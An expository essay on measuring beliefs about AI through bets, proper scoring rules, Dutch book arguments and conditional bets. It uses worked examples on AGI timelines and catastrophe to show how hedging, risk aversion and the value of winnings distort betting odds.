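# Conditional bets and tracked wagers as ways of finding out what people believe about AI

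## What a bet can reveal about a belief

A bet on a claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement to pay money according to whether the claim turns out to be true. The odds a person will accept depend in part on how probable they think the claim is, and philosophers have treated bets as a way to measure belief for about a century. Two variants adapt the method to claims for which ordinary bets work poorly. A conditional bet counts only if a stated event happens; otherwise the parties take back their stakes. In a tracked wager, the parties record the odds in advance and settle in points, play money or credit instead of cash.

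Ruth bets Owen that some company will train a new AI model before the end of 2030 without any human researcher taking part. She stakes $1 against his $4, so she gains $4 if the claim comes true and loses $1 if it fails. If the claim has probability p, her average gain in dollars is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, which is zero when p is 0.20. Odds of 4 to 1 against therefore have an implied probability of 20%, the probability at which a bet at those odds would break even in money on average. In general, anyone who stakes a to win b breaks even at a probability of a/(a + b).

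A credence is the probability a particular person assigns to a claim, as a number between 0 and 1. It can differ from the implied probability, which comes from the odds. If Ruth's credence is 0.35, she gains 75 cents on average by taking the bet. If it is 0.10, she loses 50 cents on average. If she accepts, Owen can infer at most that her credence is 0.20 or higher, and only if she cares about nothing in the bet except the money.

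### Paying for a stated probability

Owen could instead ask Ruth for a probability and use a formula, called a scoring rule, to reward her once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if people maximise their expected reward by stating their true credence.

The Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. In its reward form, the score is 1 minus the squared difference between that outcome and the stated probability. With a stated probability of 0.20, Ruth scores 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if the claim comes true and 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if it doesn't. (Forecasters usually report the squared difference alone, as a penalty, so lower is better.) Under the logarithmic rule, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, which is ln 0.20, about −1.61, if the claim comes true and ln 0.80, about −0.22, if it doesn't.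 The rules differ most at the extremes, where someone who states 0 for a claim that comes true scores 0 under the Brier rule and minus infinity under the logarithmic one.

Both rules are proper, and for the Brier rule the proof is short. Suppose Ruth's credence is c and she states some number s. By her own lights she can expect

c[1 − (1 − s)²] + (1 − c)[1 − s²],

which simplifies to 1 − c(1 − c) − (s − c)². Only the last term depends on what she states. It lowers her reward whenever s differs from c, so she does best by stating c. The squaring matters. A rule that paid 1 minus the plain, unsquared distance would look just as reasonable and would push her to the nearest extreme. The table gives her expected reward under each rule when her credence is 0.20.

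| Ruth states | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | minus infinity | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

A person can state a credence honestly and still be a poor judge of how likely the claim is. The usual test of a person's credences over time is calibration, the match between the credences and how often the claims come true. Of the claims that a calibrated person puts at 20%, about 20% come true. If Ruth put fifty claims at 20% and ten came true, that would be consistent with good calibration. A single outcome is almost no evidence either way, so if a company does train a model without researchers by 2030, that won't show that 0.20 was a mistake. It is also easy to be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who gives the yearly average as the chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but won't help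 anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

### Belief as a price

In the late 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed that a degree of belief is something like a price. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it appeared only after his death in 1930, and de Finetti published first.

Ramsey needed a way to measure how strongly a person believes something. *The subjective theory*, by the philosopher Donald Gillies, recounts that Ramsey considered using the intensity of the feeling that accompanies a belief, but rejected it because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Gillies gives the example of eating a slice of bread, which he does without any feeling of conviction, though he is quite sure that it will nourish rather than poison him. Ramsey looked instead at how far a person is prepared to act on the belief. Someone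 who goes to the station is in a sense betting that the train will run, and an explicit bet is the same sort of action with stated odds and stakes.

De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, turned this into a procedure. A person names a price for a promise of 100 lire if some event occurs, and must then trade in either direction at that price. Someone who names 30 lire has a betting ratio of 0.30, and will as readily buy as sell a promise of 10, 100 or 1,000 lire for 3, 30 or 300 lire respectively. For de Finetti, this ratio measures the person's degree of belief, and a probability is just a degree of belief. Ruth's $1 bet is a ticket that pays $5, including her own dollar, if the claim comes true. If she is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $1, her credence on this account is 0.20.

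In much of his paper, de Finetti attacks the rival view that a probability is the limit that a frequency approaches in an endless run of trials. He objects that people only ever care about a finite number of trials, and that changing the results of any finite number doesn't move the limit. The objection is stronger for a claim like Ruth's, which has no run of trials behind it, though she can still name a price for a bet on it.

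Requiring someone to take either side of a bet is meant to make the price they name reflect what they believe. Gillies gives the example of a share dealer, who will quote a low price if he knows that a customer wants to sell and a high one if he knows that the customer wants to buy. If the dealer has to quote before he knows which, Gillies argues, he must give his true opinion.

That slightly overstates the incentive to price honestly. Suppose Ruth's credence is 0.20 but she prices the $5 ticket at $1.50. If Owen sells her the ticket, she expects to lose 50 cents, and if he buys it from her, she expects to gain 50 cents. If she thinks he is equally likely to do either, the two cancel and the false price costs her nothing on average. The honest price of $1 protects her, since it is the only price at which she expects no loss whichever side he picks. A proper scoring rule gives her a stronger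 reason to be honest, because reporting anything other than her credence lowers her expected reward.

### What a Dutch book proves

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Suppose Ruth prices three tickets on when a company will first train a model without human researchers. Each pays $100 if its period is correct. She asks $20 for "by the end of 2030", $40 for "2031 to 2040" and $30 for "later or never". Exactly one ticket must pay, so Owen buys all three for $90 and collects $100. If her prices had totaled $110, he would have sold her the set for the same certain profit. Ruth can avoid a guaranteed loss only if her prices add up to the $100 prize. De Finetti derived the addition law of probability from this arithmetic, using an example of a contest with three possible results.

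The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem for all the basic axioms of probability: no probability lies below 0 or above 1, a logical certainty has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible claims add. If a person's betting ratios break any of these axioms, some set of bets at those ratios guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny each proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss if the ratios obey the axioms.

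So incoherent prices can be exploited, but they may never be. Ruth may never meet an Owen, she can decline to trade, and an opponent who took the wrong side of the three tickets would give her a sure gain. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, argues that such objections apply only to the betting story and not to the situation it illustrates. Owning all three tickets is the same as owning $100, yet Ruth has valued it at $90. She has put two prices on the same thing because it was described to her in two ways. Armendt calls this divided-mind inconsistency and considers it a flaw in her judgements even if no money changes hands, though he allows that the flaw may be small and that other considerations can outweigh it.

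This reading is more defensible, and it also shows that coherence is a weak requirement. Prices of $20, $40 and $40 meet it, and so do prices of $98, $1 and $1, because both sets add up to $100. At least one set must be badly wrong about the future of AI, so the argument doesn't show whether coherent prices are well calibrated. It also can't establish that Ruth's prices are her beliefs, because it assumes a link between the two.

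### Where the price and the belief come apart

De Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting ratios. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that this cannot be right. They imagine a Zen monk who has views on how probable things are but no preferences about what happens. No bet attracts or repels him, so he has degrees of belief but no betting ratios. They conclude that theorists should treat degree of belief as a basic notion rather than define it through bets or preferences.

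Perhaps nobody is that detached, but the odds ordinary bettors post can also differ from their confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who must post odds on a statement they know to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes them to a sure loss, so they may do better to choose 0 or 1, even though their evidence supports only middling confidence.

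Rabinowicz and Eriksson raise a different difficulty in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. Whether a person would accept a bet depends on the credence they would have once it was offered, and the offer can change that credence. Ruth may be nearly certain that nobody will offer her a bet today. If someone then offers her a bet on that very claim, she will refuse to back it at any odds, because the offer has made it false. Few offers interfere so completely, but if a stranger offers her generous odds on the 2030 claim, she will wonder what he knows and may change her credence as a result.

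These cases show that a person's credence is not the same thing as the price at which they would bet. They are compatible with a weaker view, that the price is evidence about the credence and that the quality of this evidence depends on the circumstances. Gillies holds a similar view. He thinks betting is a reasonable measure of belief in many cases, but not in some, such as belief in a universal scientific law.

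### Sincerity, precision and calibration

Advocates of betting say it makes people sincere, precise and well calibrated. The case for sincerity is the most direct. Someone who exaggerates the probability of the 2030 claim to win attention loses no money by doing so, but would start to lose money if they had to trade at the probability they announce. The stake has to be large enough to matter, but Ramsey warned that large money bets distort the measurement, while small ones run into people's "reluctance to bother about trifles". Gillies replies that a moderate stake will usually work, at least with a cooperative subject.

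Precision is a more doubtful gain. A bet requires a person to replace "unlikely" with a number, which may be more exact than their belief. De Finetti granted that exact degrees of belief are a fiction, but he thought it a useful one because it makes the mathematics work and does no harm to people who remember that the results are approximate. Gillies notes that real share dealers quote different prices for buying and selling. Ruth might likewise be willing to buy the $5 ticket at 75 cents and sell it at $1.75, but not to trade at any price in between. Then "somewhere from 0.15 to 0.35" describes her opinion better than 0.20 does, and a procedure that requires a single price will hide that range.

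Neither guarantees calibration. A person can sincerely price the ticket at $4.50, know exactly why, and still be wrong nine times in ten about claims of that kind. Finding this out takes many settled bets and a record of them. De Finetti used to have his students, and the porter, quote betting ratios on Italian football matches. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football than anybody else in the room. The bets revealed his knowledge only because the results kept coming in.

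Many claims about advanced AI are harder to bet on than a football match, which ends the same day with an undisputed score, because they concern outcomes that are distant or hard to word. Ruth and Owen could still be arguing in 2031 over whether an engineer who approved the computing budget "took part". If the claim is about a catastrophe or an economy transformed by AI, the money may be worth little to the winner. The other party may also know more. For example, an employee of an AI company knows more about its unreleased models than an outsider does, which gives the outsider a reason to turn down odds that match their own credence.

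## How the value of the prize distorts the odds

The break-even calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable, but a dollar's value to Ruth may depend on whether she wins. If a company does train a model without human researchers, she may by then be much richer, in which case an extra dollar will matter less to her, or out of work, in which case it will matter more. The price she is willing to pay then differs from her credence, even if she is honest.

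Take a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and let q be the price at which Ruth is indifferent between buying it and leaving it alone. Her credence is p. A dollar is worth u to her if the claim is true and v if it is false. Buying the ticket gains her 1 − q dollars if the claim is true and costs her q dollars if it is false, so she is indifferent when

pu(1 − q) = (1 − p)vq.

Solving for the price gives

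q = pu / (pu + (1 − p)v).

Unless she is certain one way or the other, this equals p only when u = v. If her credence is 20% and a dollar is worth a quarter as much to her when the claim is true as when it is false, q is 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. In odds, her credence is 4 to 1 against, but she will want 16 to 1 before she bets, because each dollar she wins is worth only a quarter of each dollar she risks.

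| Value of a dollar if the claim is true, relative to its value if false | Price at a credence of 20% | Price at a credence of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5.9 cents | 20 cents |
| One half | 11.1 cents | 33.3 cents |
| The same | 20 cents | 50 cents |
| Twice | 33.3 cents | 66.7 cents |
| Four times | 50 cents | 80 cents |

If Owen sees Ruth pay 20 cents for a bet that pays a dollar, her credence could be 20%. It could also be 50%, if a dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to her if she is right as if she is wrong. For a bet on human extinction, the winnings would be worthless, so the price would be zero at any credence short of certainty.

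### Why coherence does not expose the error

Ruth's prices can all be consistent with one another despite a distortion this large, as Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (1990). They accept that the Dutch book argument tests whether a person bets coherently, but conclude that it doesn't measure what the person believes, because the value of the prize can depend on how things turn out.

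Ruth's three tickets, each paying $100 if its period is correct, illustrate the problem. Suppose her credences are 20% for "by the end of 2030", 40% for "2031 to 2040" and 40% for "later or never", and that a dollar is worth a quarter, a half and the whole of its present value to her in those three cases. Multiplying each credence by the matching value gives 5, 20 and 40. Rescaling these to add up to $100 gives her prices of $7.69, $30.77 and $61.54. Owen can't construct a Dutch book against these prices, because credences weighted and rescaled in this way obey the axioms of probability whatever the weights.

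A second bettor might value a dollar equally in all three cases and actually have credences of 7.69%, 30.77% and 61.54%. She would name the same prices as Ruth. As long as the stakes are small, the two would accept and refuse the same bets, so we couldn't tell them apart by offering more bets in dollars.

Changing the prize helps less than one would expect. If Ruth values a kilogram of rice equally in all three cases, she will price tickets that pay 100 kilograms at 20, 40 and 40 kilograms. These prices and her dollar prices are each coherent, but they imply different odds. An observer can conclude that the value of dollars relative to rice depends on what happens with AI, but can't tell from her trades alone which of the two has a steady value, or whether either does.

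### Shareholders, workers and hedging

When u and v differ, the usual reason is that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. A common simplifying assumption is that its value is inversely proportional to wealth. Consider an owner of AI shares who will have $400,000 if the claim is true and $100,000 if it is false. A dollar is worth a quarter as much to him if the claim is true, so with a credence of 20% he will pay at most 5.9 cents for the ticket. He would gladly sell it at 10 cents as a hedge, meaning a bet that pays when the rest of his fortune does badly, but the sale looks like scepticism about AI.

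The distortion goes the other way for a translator whose job AI threatens. If her wealth, including future earnings, would be half as large if the claim were true, a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in that case, so with the same 20% credence she will pay up to 33 cents. Someone who inferred beliefs from the bets would wrongly conclude that the investor doubts the claim and the translator believes it.

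Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested for this kind of distortion with two ten-sided dice. Their subjects stated probabilities for various results of a roll and earned money under the Brier rule. Because dice have known probabilities, the experimenters could measure the bias in each report. Subjects who also stood to receive a bonus if the event happened reported significantly lower probabilities for it, as the theory predicts for people who dislike risk. When subjects could place a side bet on the event, the size of the bet correlated with the bias in the report. The effects were generally in the predicted direction, though their sizes didn't match the theory perfectly. They appeared even though the bonuses were surely trivial next to a career or a pension.

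Free trading can remove the connection between price and belief. Suppose a market sells Ruth's ticket at 30 cents. Ruth, whose credence is 20%, sells tickets. Each sale makes her poorer if the claim is true, so a dollar becomes worth more to her in that case. She stops when her indifference price reaches 30 cents. Owen, whose credence is 40%, buys until his falls to 30 cents. Both will then give the same answer if offered one more small bet. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, report particularly extreme results for a market at equilibrium, and Armantier and Treich likewise find a region of their model in which the stated probability doesn't depend on the person's belief at all. Ruth and Owen still hold different numbers of tickets, which provides information that their prices don't.

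### Risk aversion and the size of the stake

A large stake distorts the price a bettor will accept, even if the claim doesn't otherwise affect their wealth, because the bet can make them much richer or poorer. Suppose Ruth has $100,000 whatever happens with AI, and again values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to her wealth. At her credence of 20%, a ticket that pays $50,000 if the claim is true has a break-even price of $10,000. She will pay only about $8,300 for it, and she will ask about $12,500 to sell one to Owen. These prices imply probabilities of about 17% and 25%. For a $50 ticket, both prices are within a cent of $10.

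The distortion is different with scoring rules, because the person has to give a report and can't decline to play. Under the Brier rule, a report of 0.50 earns 0.75 whatever happens, so it removes all the risk. Risk-averse people therefore shade their reports towards one half. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, calculate that a person with one plausible degree of risk aversion would report 34% for a credence of 30%, and 66% for a credence of 70%. A sufficiently risk-averse person would report 50% for either. A "proper" scoring rule therefore guarantees that honest reporting is the best strategy only for people who want to maximise their average reward in money.

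### Betting to be seen

People also bet for attention, which moves the odds towards the position they want to be seen defending. If a public bet on AI progress brings Ruth attention that she values at 50 cents, she will pay up to $1.50 for a $5 ticket that is worth $1 at her credence of 20%, and her price will imply a probability of 30%. A public sceptic who has the same credence and values the attention equally would sell the ticket for as little as 50 cents, implying 10%. Embarrassment at losing in public has the opposite effect, because it makes both of them hold out for better odds.

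Unlike the distortion from risk aversion, this one gets worse as stakes shrink. On a $500 ticket, the same 50 cents' worth of attention would move Ruth's implied probability only from 20% to 20.1%.

### Three proposed corrections

De Finetti's remedy was to keep the payoffs small. He assumed that for small enough sums, a person's attitude to risk makes no practical difference, and he called this the "hypothesis of rigidity". The assumption holds for the $50 ticket, but only because Ruth's wealth in that example was the same whether or not the claim came true. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, show that small payoffs are not sufficient in general. The person's fortune, apart from the payoffs, must also be independent of the event. The shareholder in the earlier example does not meet this condition, and he will price a one-cent ticket at the same 5.9% as a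 one-dollar ticket. It is hard to think of anyone who meets it for claims about AI transforming the economy.

Even when a person has no outside stake, making the payments small may not remove the bias. Kadane and colleagues find that as the payments approach zero, the stated probability approaches the true credence. Armantier and Treich find that cutting the payments may have no effect if the person's aversion to risking a given share of their wealth is the same at every level of wealth. The results are compatible because Armantier and Treich assume that the person starts with no wealth, so even a tiny payment would be all the money they have. Nobody is in that position, but Harrison and colleagues point out that laboratory subjects behave as if they were risk averse over quite small sums. In the dice experiment, higher payments produced larger biases, while reports made for no payment were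 less biased but noisier.

A cleverer remedy is to pay people in lottery tickets. Harrison and colleagues use the Brier rule to award points from 0 to 100, and each point adds one percentage point to the chance of winning $50. In their example, a ball is drawn from a cage of red and white balls. Someone who reports 30% for red gets a 51% chance of the prize if the ball is red and a 91% chance if it is white. The only final results are $50 or nothing, so anyone who prefers more money to less wants the highest overall chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Reporting their true credence gives them that chance.

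For years, experimental economists generally agreed that such lotteries work in theory but not with real people. Harrison and colleagues blame the earlier failures on complications in the experiments, such as strategic games and how subjects were paid for several choices. In their own experiment, lottery payment shifted reports in the direction expected if it reduced the effect of risk aversion. The average report under lottery payment also equalled the credence they estimated statistically for subjects paid in cash, after correcting for risk aversion. They caution that the method may not work for every population or setting. One reason for doubt is that people must correctly combine one probability with another, and Armantier and Treich found larger biases when the probabilities in their experiment were compounded or complex.

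Lottery payment corrects only for risk aversion, which is the more serious limit for AI claims. Kadane and colleagues show that it yields the true credence as long as the person has no other stake in the event. If winning $50 means a quarter as much to Ruth when the claim is true as when it is false, her best report is again 5.9%, because u and v multiply her chances in the lottery just as they multiplied her dollars in the original bet.

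The remaining option is to ask people about their outside wealth and correct for it. In principle, dividing the odds implied by the price by u/v gives the odds that match the credence, but the result depends heavily on the value used for u/v. From a price of 5.9 cents, a researcher would infer a credence of 11% if a dollar is worth half as much to Ruth with the claim true, 20% if it is worth a quarter as much, and 33% if it is worth an eighth. Ruth would have to say how rich she expects to be in a world that nobody has seen, including her future earnings as well as her savings. Her answer would itself be a belief about AI, and no bet would give her a reason to report it honestly.

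### The "tax on bullshit" and the portfolio objection

The best-known slogan in favor of betting is the title of the economist Alex Tabarrok's 2012 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. The forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Barack Obama a high chance of re-election, had offered one of his critics a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times* disapproved. Tabarrok replied that a bet costs a bullshitter more than an honest person, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. He also proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds from his model, choose the side at random, and tell him which side he had only after the election.

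Hiding Silver's side of the bet from him would stop him from hedging, but it would also weaken the incentive for accuracy that Tabarrok wanted. When either side is equally likely, a false forecast costs him nothing on average, as with Ruth's mispriced $5 ticket, so only a dislike of risk would give him a reason to be accurate.

Noah Smith (2013), in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, answered the slogan with two bets of his own. The economist Brad DeLong gave him 50 to 1 that US inflation would not exceed 5% by July 2015. Taken alone, the bet suggests that Smith gave high inflation a probability above 2%. But he had also bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay below 5%, giving odds of 25 to 1, which taken alone suggests a probability below about 4%. With one pizza dinner staked on each side, low inflation left him even and high inflation won him 25 dinners, so he could hold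 both bets whatever he believed. (The terms that DeLong (2014), in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, later reprinted also required unemployment not to have averaged below 6%. Smith was safe only if his bet with Chovanec had the same condition.)

Smith draws his general point from portfolio theory, in which investors judge an asset by how it combines with everything else they own. Because a bet is also an asset, he argues that learning what a bettor believes would require seeing their whole portfolio. He also says he made the DeLong bet largely to publicise how low inflation was and to have an excuse for pizza.

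Tabarrok conceded part of this in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), writing that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily". Smith's trick requires a second bet that offsets the first, and for most claims nobody offers one. Tabarrok had once bet on how an expert would answer a question, a bet that would be hard to offset in any market. He also denied that portfolios reveal beliefs any better, since there are far more possible futures than assets.

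This is a good answer to the pizza bets, but it doesn't cover the translator. Her exposure comes from her job rather than a second bet, and because she can't easily sell it elsewhere, a bet on AI is even more useful to her as insurance. Scarce markets make deliberate arbitrage harder but don't prevent this kind of hedging. Tabarrok's argument is strongest for claims like the expert's answer, which don't affect anyone's fortune, and much weaker for a claim about AI replacing the people who build it.

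A market price does not necessarily remove this distortion either. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* debated whether other traders would profit by taking the opposite side until the distortion disappeared. One of them pointed out that corn growers hedge by selling corn futures and pig farmers by buying them, so their effects can cancel. If advanced AI would make most traders richer, too few people may hedge in the other direction, and the price of the ticket will tend to be lower than the probability the traders believe is right.

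For the same reason, refusing a bet is weaker evidence that someone doesn't believe what they say. A contributor to Econlib complains that people treat anyone who declines a bet as insincere, as though fear of losing money were the only possible motive. The shareholder who turns down the ticket sincerely believes both that the claim has a 20% chance of being true and that the ticket isn't worth 10 cents to them.

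Tabarrok also argues that betting makes people more careful and precise, because they have to agree on terms that somebody can later check. This argument doesn't depend on the odds, since even a bettor who is only hedging has to agree with the other side on what would count as winning. Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution in the same month, doubted that small bets are authentic and compared them to loyalty to a sports team. Tabarrok replied that small bets do change what people say, though he cited no particular study.

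## Conditional bets and the credences they measure

Much of the disagreement about advanced AI concerns what would follow if it arrived. An ordinary bet on an AI catastrophe also depends on whether advanced AI will arrive at all, and a single price doesn't show what the bettor believes about each question. A conditional bet isolates the first question by returning the stakes if advanced AI never arrives.

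Suppose Ruth has a credence of 40% that by the end of 2030 some company will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. She has a credence of 6% that AGI will arrive by then and that AI will then cause a catastrophe by the end of 2040, say one that kills a million people. Owen sells her a called-off ticket on a catastrophe given AGI. It pays $1 if both happen and nothing if AGI arrives without a catastrophe. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2030, Owen refunds the price.

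| What happens | Ruth's credence | The ticket pays | Ruth's gain at a price of 15 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030, then catastrophe | 6% | $1 | 85 cents |
| AGI by 2030, no catastrophe | 34% | nothing | −15 cents |
| No AGI by 2030 | 60% | the price back | 0 |

Call the condition B, the catastrophe A and the price x. Ruth breaks even on average when

P(A and B)(1 − x) − P(B without A)x = 0.

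The two probabilities in this equation add up to P(B), so it simplifies to P(A and B) = xP(B), and the fair price is

x = P(A and B)/P(B).

For Ruth this is 0.06/0.40, or 15 cents. The ratio is the standard definition of the conditional probability of A given B, so the price measures her conditional credence, which is how probable she thinks a catastrophe is if AGI arrives by 2030. If she were certain that AGI wouldn't arrive by then, the ratio would be undefined. She would expect her money back whatever she paid, so the price wouldn't measure her conditional credence.

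### The same bet from two ordinary tickets

Ruth could have made the same bet with two ordinary tickets. One pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 and a catastrophe follows, and is worth 6 cents to her. The other pays 15 cents if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, and is worth 60% of that to her, or 9 cents. Together they cost 15 cents and pay the same as the called-off ticket in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds a conditional bet from the same two parts.

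Anyone who quotes a different price for the called-off ticket has therefore given two prices for the same bet. Suppose Ruth quotes 25 cents. Owen sells her the called-off ticket at that price and buys the equivalent pair of ordinary tickets from her, paying 6 cents for the $1 ticket and 15 cents for a ticket that pays 25 cents if AGI doesn't arrive. He takes in 25 cents and spends 21, and whatever happens, the tickets he holds pay exactly what he owes Ruth, so he keeps 4 cents. If she had quoted 10 cents, he would have made the opposite trades and kept 2 cents. In general, his certain profit is the difference between her quote and the ratio, multiplied by P(B).

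This Dutch book shows that Ruth's three prices are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. A quote of 25 cents would be consistent if her credence in AGI followed by catastrophe were 10% instead of 6%.

The called-off ticket also removes one of the distortions that come from the value of the prize. Suppose a dollar will be worth half as much to Ruth if AGI arrives, with or without a catastrophe. That lowers her price for an ordinary ticket on AGI. Her price for the called-off ticket is still 15 cents, because she wins or loses money on it only if AGI arrives, so the change halves the value of both her possible gain and her possible loss. But the ticket doesn't correct for the catastrophe's own effect on the value of her winnings. If a catastrophe would itself halve that value, her price drops to about 8 cents.

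### Two ways to read "if"

A ticket on the sentence "if AGI arrives by 2030, a catastrophe will follow" could be a very different bet. In elementary logic, "if B, then A" is equivalent to "either no B, or A", which is true whenever B is false. Ruth's credence in the either-or claim is 60% + 6% = 66%. It differs from 15% only because of the case without AGI, where the either-or ticket pays a dollar and the called-off ticket returns 15 cents. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 1% would think the either-or ticket worth at least 99 cents, even if they thought AGI would be harmless.

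The choice of reading can also determine whether a person's credences are coherent. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* gives the example of someone who puts 90% on p, 70% on q and 80% on "if p then q". These numbers are coherent on the either-or reading, but not if the 80% is a conditional credence, because "p and q" would then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, more than the 70% for q alone.

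Ramsey described the other reading in a 1929 footnote. He wrote that when two people argue about "if p, will q?" and are unsure of p, they add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. They are settling their degrees of belief in q given p, and these become void if p turns out false. Philosophers now call this the Ramsey test, and the called-off ticket applies the same idea to a bet. Many psychologists go further and hold that the probability of an everyday "if p then q" is the probability of q given p. *Understanding Conditionals in the East* reports that this claim is known as the Equation.

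The Equation is hard to maintain if "if p then q" is a claim like any other. The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that, outside trivial cases, no claim can have a probability that always matches the conditional probability. Suppose there were such a claim, C, for a catastrophe given AGI. Ruth's credence in C would then be 15%, and it would keep matching her conditional credence as she learned new things. Her overall credence in a catastrophe is 9%, because she thinks there is a 5% chance of one even if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030. If she learned that a catastrophe was coming, her conditional credence would be 100%, and so would her credence in C. If she learned that none was coming, both would be 0%. Her present credence in C must be the average of 100% and 0%, weighted by 9% and 91%, which is 9% rather than 15%. The two figures agree only when the condition makes no difference to her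 credence in a catastrophe, so C can't exist in general.

Some philosophers reply that "if" expresses a different claim for each state of belief. More commonly, defenders of the idea have stopped treating conditionals as ordinary claims. *Deduction with uncertain conditionals* describes one such approach, by Gilio and Sanfilippo, in which a conditional has the value 1 if both parts are true, 0 if only the condition is true, and x if the condition is false, where x is the person's conditional credence. A called-off ticket bought for x pays the same three amounts. Ruth and Owen don't need to agree on what "if" means in English, as long as their contract specifies what happens to the money if AGI doesn't arrive.

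### Supposing the condition and learning it

Supposing that AGI has arrived differs from finding out that it has. Under conditionalization, the usual rule for learning, if Ruth learns B and nothing more, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given B. Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for this rule too. Suppose Ruth plans to lower her credence in a catastrophe to 10% if AGI arrives. Owen sells her the called-off ticket today for 15 cents, knowing that he can buy it back for 10 cents if AGI arrives. He also sells her, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 5 cents if AGI arrives. Owen gains 2 cents either way. If AGI doesn't arrive, he refunds the 15 cents and keeps the 2 cents from the second ticket. If it does, the 5 cents he makes by buying back the first ticket cover the 5 cents he pays out on the second.

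Bas van Fraassen pointed out a gap in this argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts his point. Owen can arrange his trades only if Ruth has committed in advance to breaking the rule in a particular way. If she has no plan, he doesn't know today which side to take. The argument therefore counts against planning to break the rule, but doesn't show that Ruth's credence must be 15% on the day AGI arrives.

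She probably won't be, because nobody will learn only that AGI has arrived. The announcement might come with two years of results from outside safety tests, and Ruth might reasonably drop to 5% after reading them. In some cases, learning the condition itself changes the answer. Ruth is nearly certain that if a company has already built AGI in secret, no outsider knows about it. If she learned that a company had done so, she would reject the claim that no outsider knows, since she is an outsider herself.

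For these reasons, Owen can't find out Ruth's present conditional credence by waiting until 2031 and asking her then. Her later opinion may also be a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts David Christensen's example of a man who has just taken a drug that will make him believe in an hour that he can fly. He should not be confident now that he can fly, even supposing that he will believe it.

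### Recombining credences to find a disagreement

Conditional credences combine into an unconditional one by the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given no B)P(no B).

For Ruth this is 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.09. The table compares her with Owen and a third forecaster, Priya.

| | AGI by 2030 | Catastrophe, given AGI | Catastrophe, given no AGI | Catastrophe overall |
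|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40% | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Owen | 10% | 45% | 5% | 9% |
| Priya | 80% | 25% | 5% | 21% |

Ruth and Owen have the same overall credence in a catastrophe only because two large disagreements cancel out. They have no reason to bet with each other on a catastrophe, but Ruth would gladly buy an ordinary ticket on AGI from Owen at 25 cents, and Owen would gladly buy the called-off ticket from her at 30 cents.

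Ruth and Priya disagree by 12 percentage points. Ruth's overall figure would rise from 9% to 13% if she adopted only Priya's credence in AGI, or only Priya's credence in a catastrophe given AGI. Each change alone adds 4 points, and the remaining 4 appear only when she makes both. An argument confined to AI timelines would therefore leave most of their disagreement in place. The same method extends to longer chains of conditions, but it doesn't show what causes what, which matters especially when the condition is a policy.

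The formula is also useful when the news is uncertain, as news of AGI probably would be. Richard Jeffrey proposed that people keep their conditional credences fixed and change only the weights. If Ruth becomes 80% confident in 2030 that a new system is AGI, her credence in a catastrophe becomes 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 13%. Jeffrey didn't treat this as a strict requirement, because the news can also change the conditional credences.

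### Conditions that probably won't happen

A called-off bet gives Ruth little reason to be careful if she expects Owen to refund it. Suppose a sponsor pays her up to $100 under the Brier rule for stating her credence in a catastrophe given AGI, but only if AGI arrives. Stating s when her credence is c lowers her expected payment by

$100 × P(B) × (s − c)².

The rule is still proper, but the expected penalty for misreporting shrinks in proportion to P(B). If she reports 50% when she believes 15%, she loses $4.90 on average if her credence in AGI is 40%, but only 12 cents if it is 1%.

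Other motives, such as the wish for attention, don't shrink with it. If the attention is again worth 50 cents to Ruth, whether or not AGI ever arrives, she will pay more for a called-off ticket than it is worth to her. If the ticket pays $5 and is worth 75 cents to her, she will pay up to $2 for it when her credence in AGI is 40%. With a credence of 1%, she would pay the full $5. That price would imply that she is certain of a catastrophe given AGI, and overpaying would cost her about 4 cents on average.

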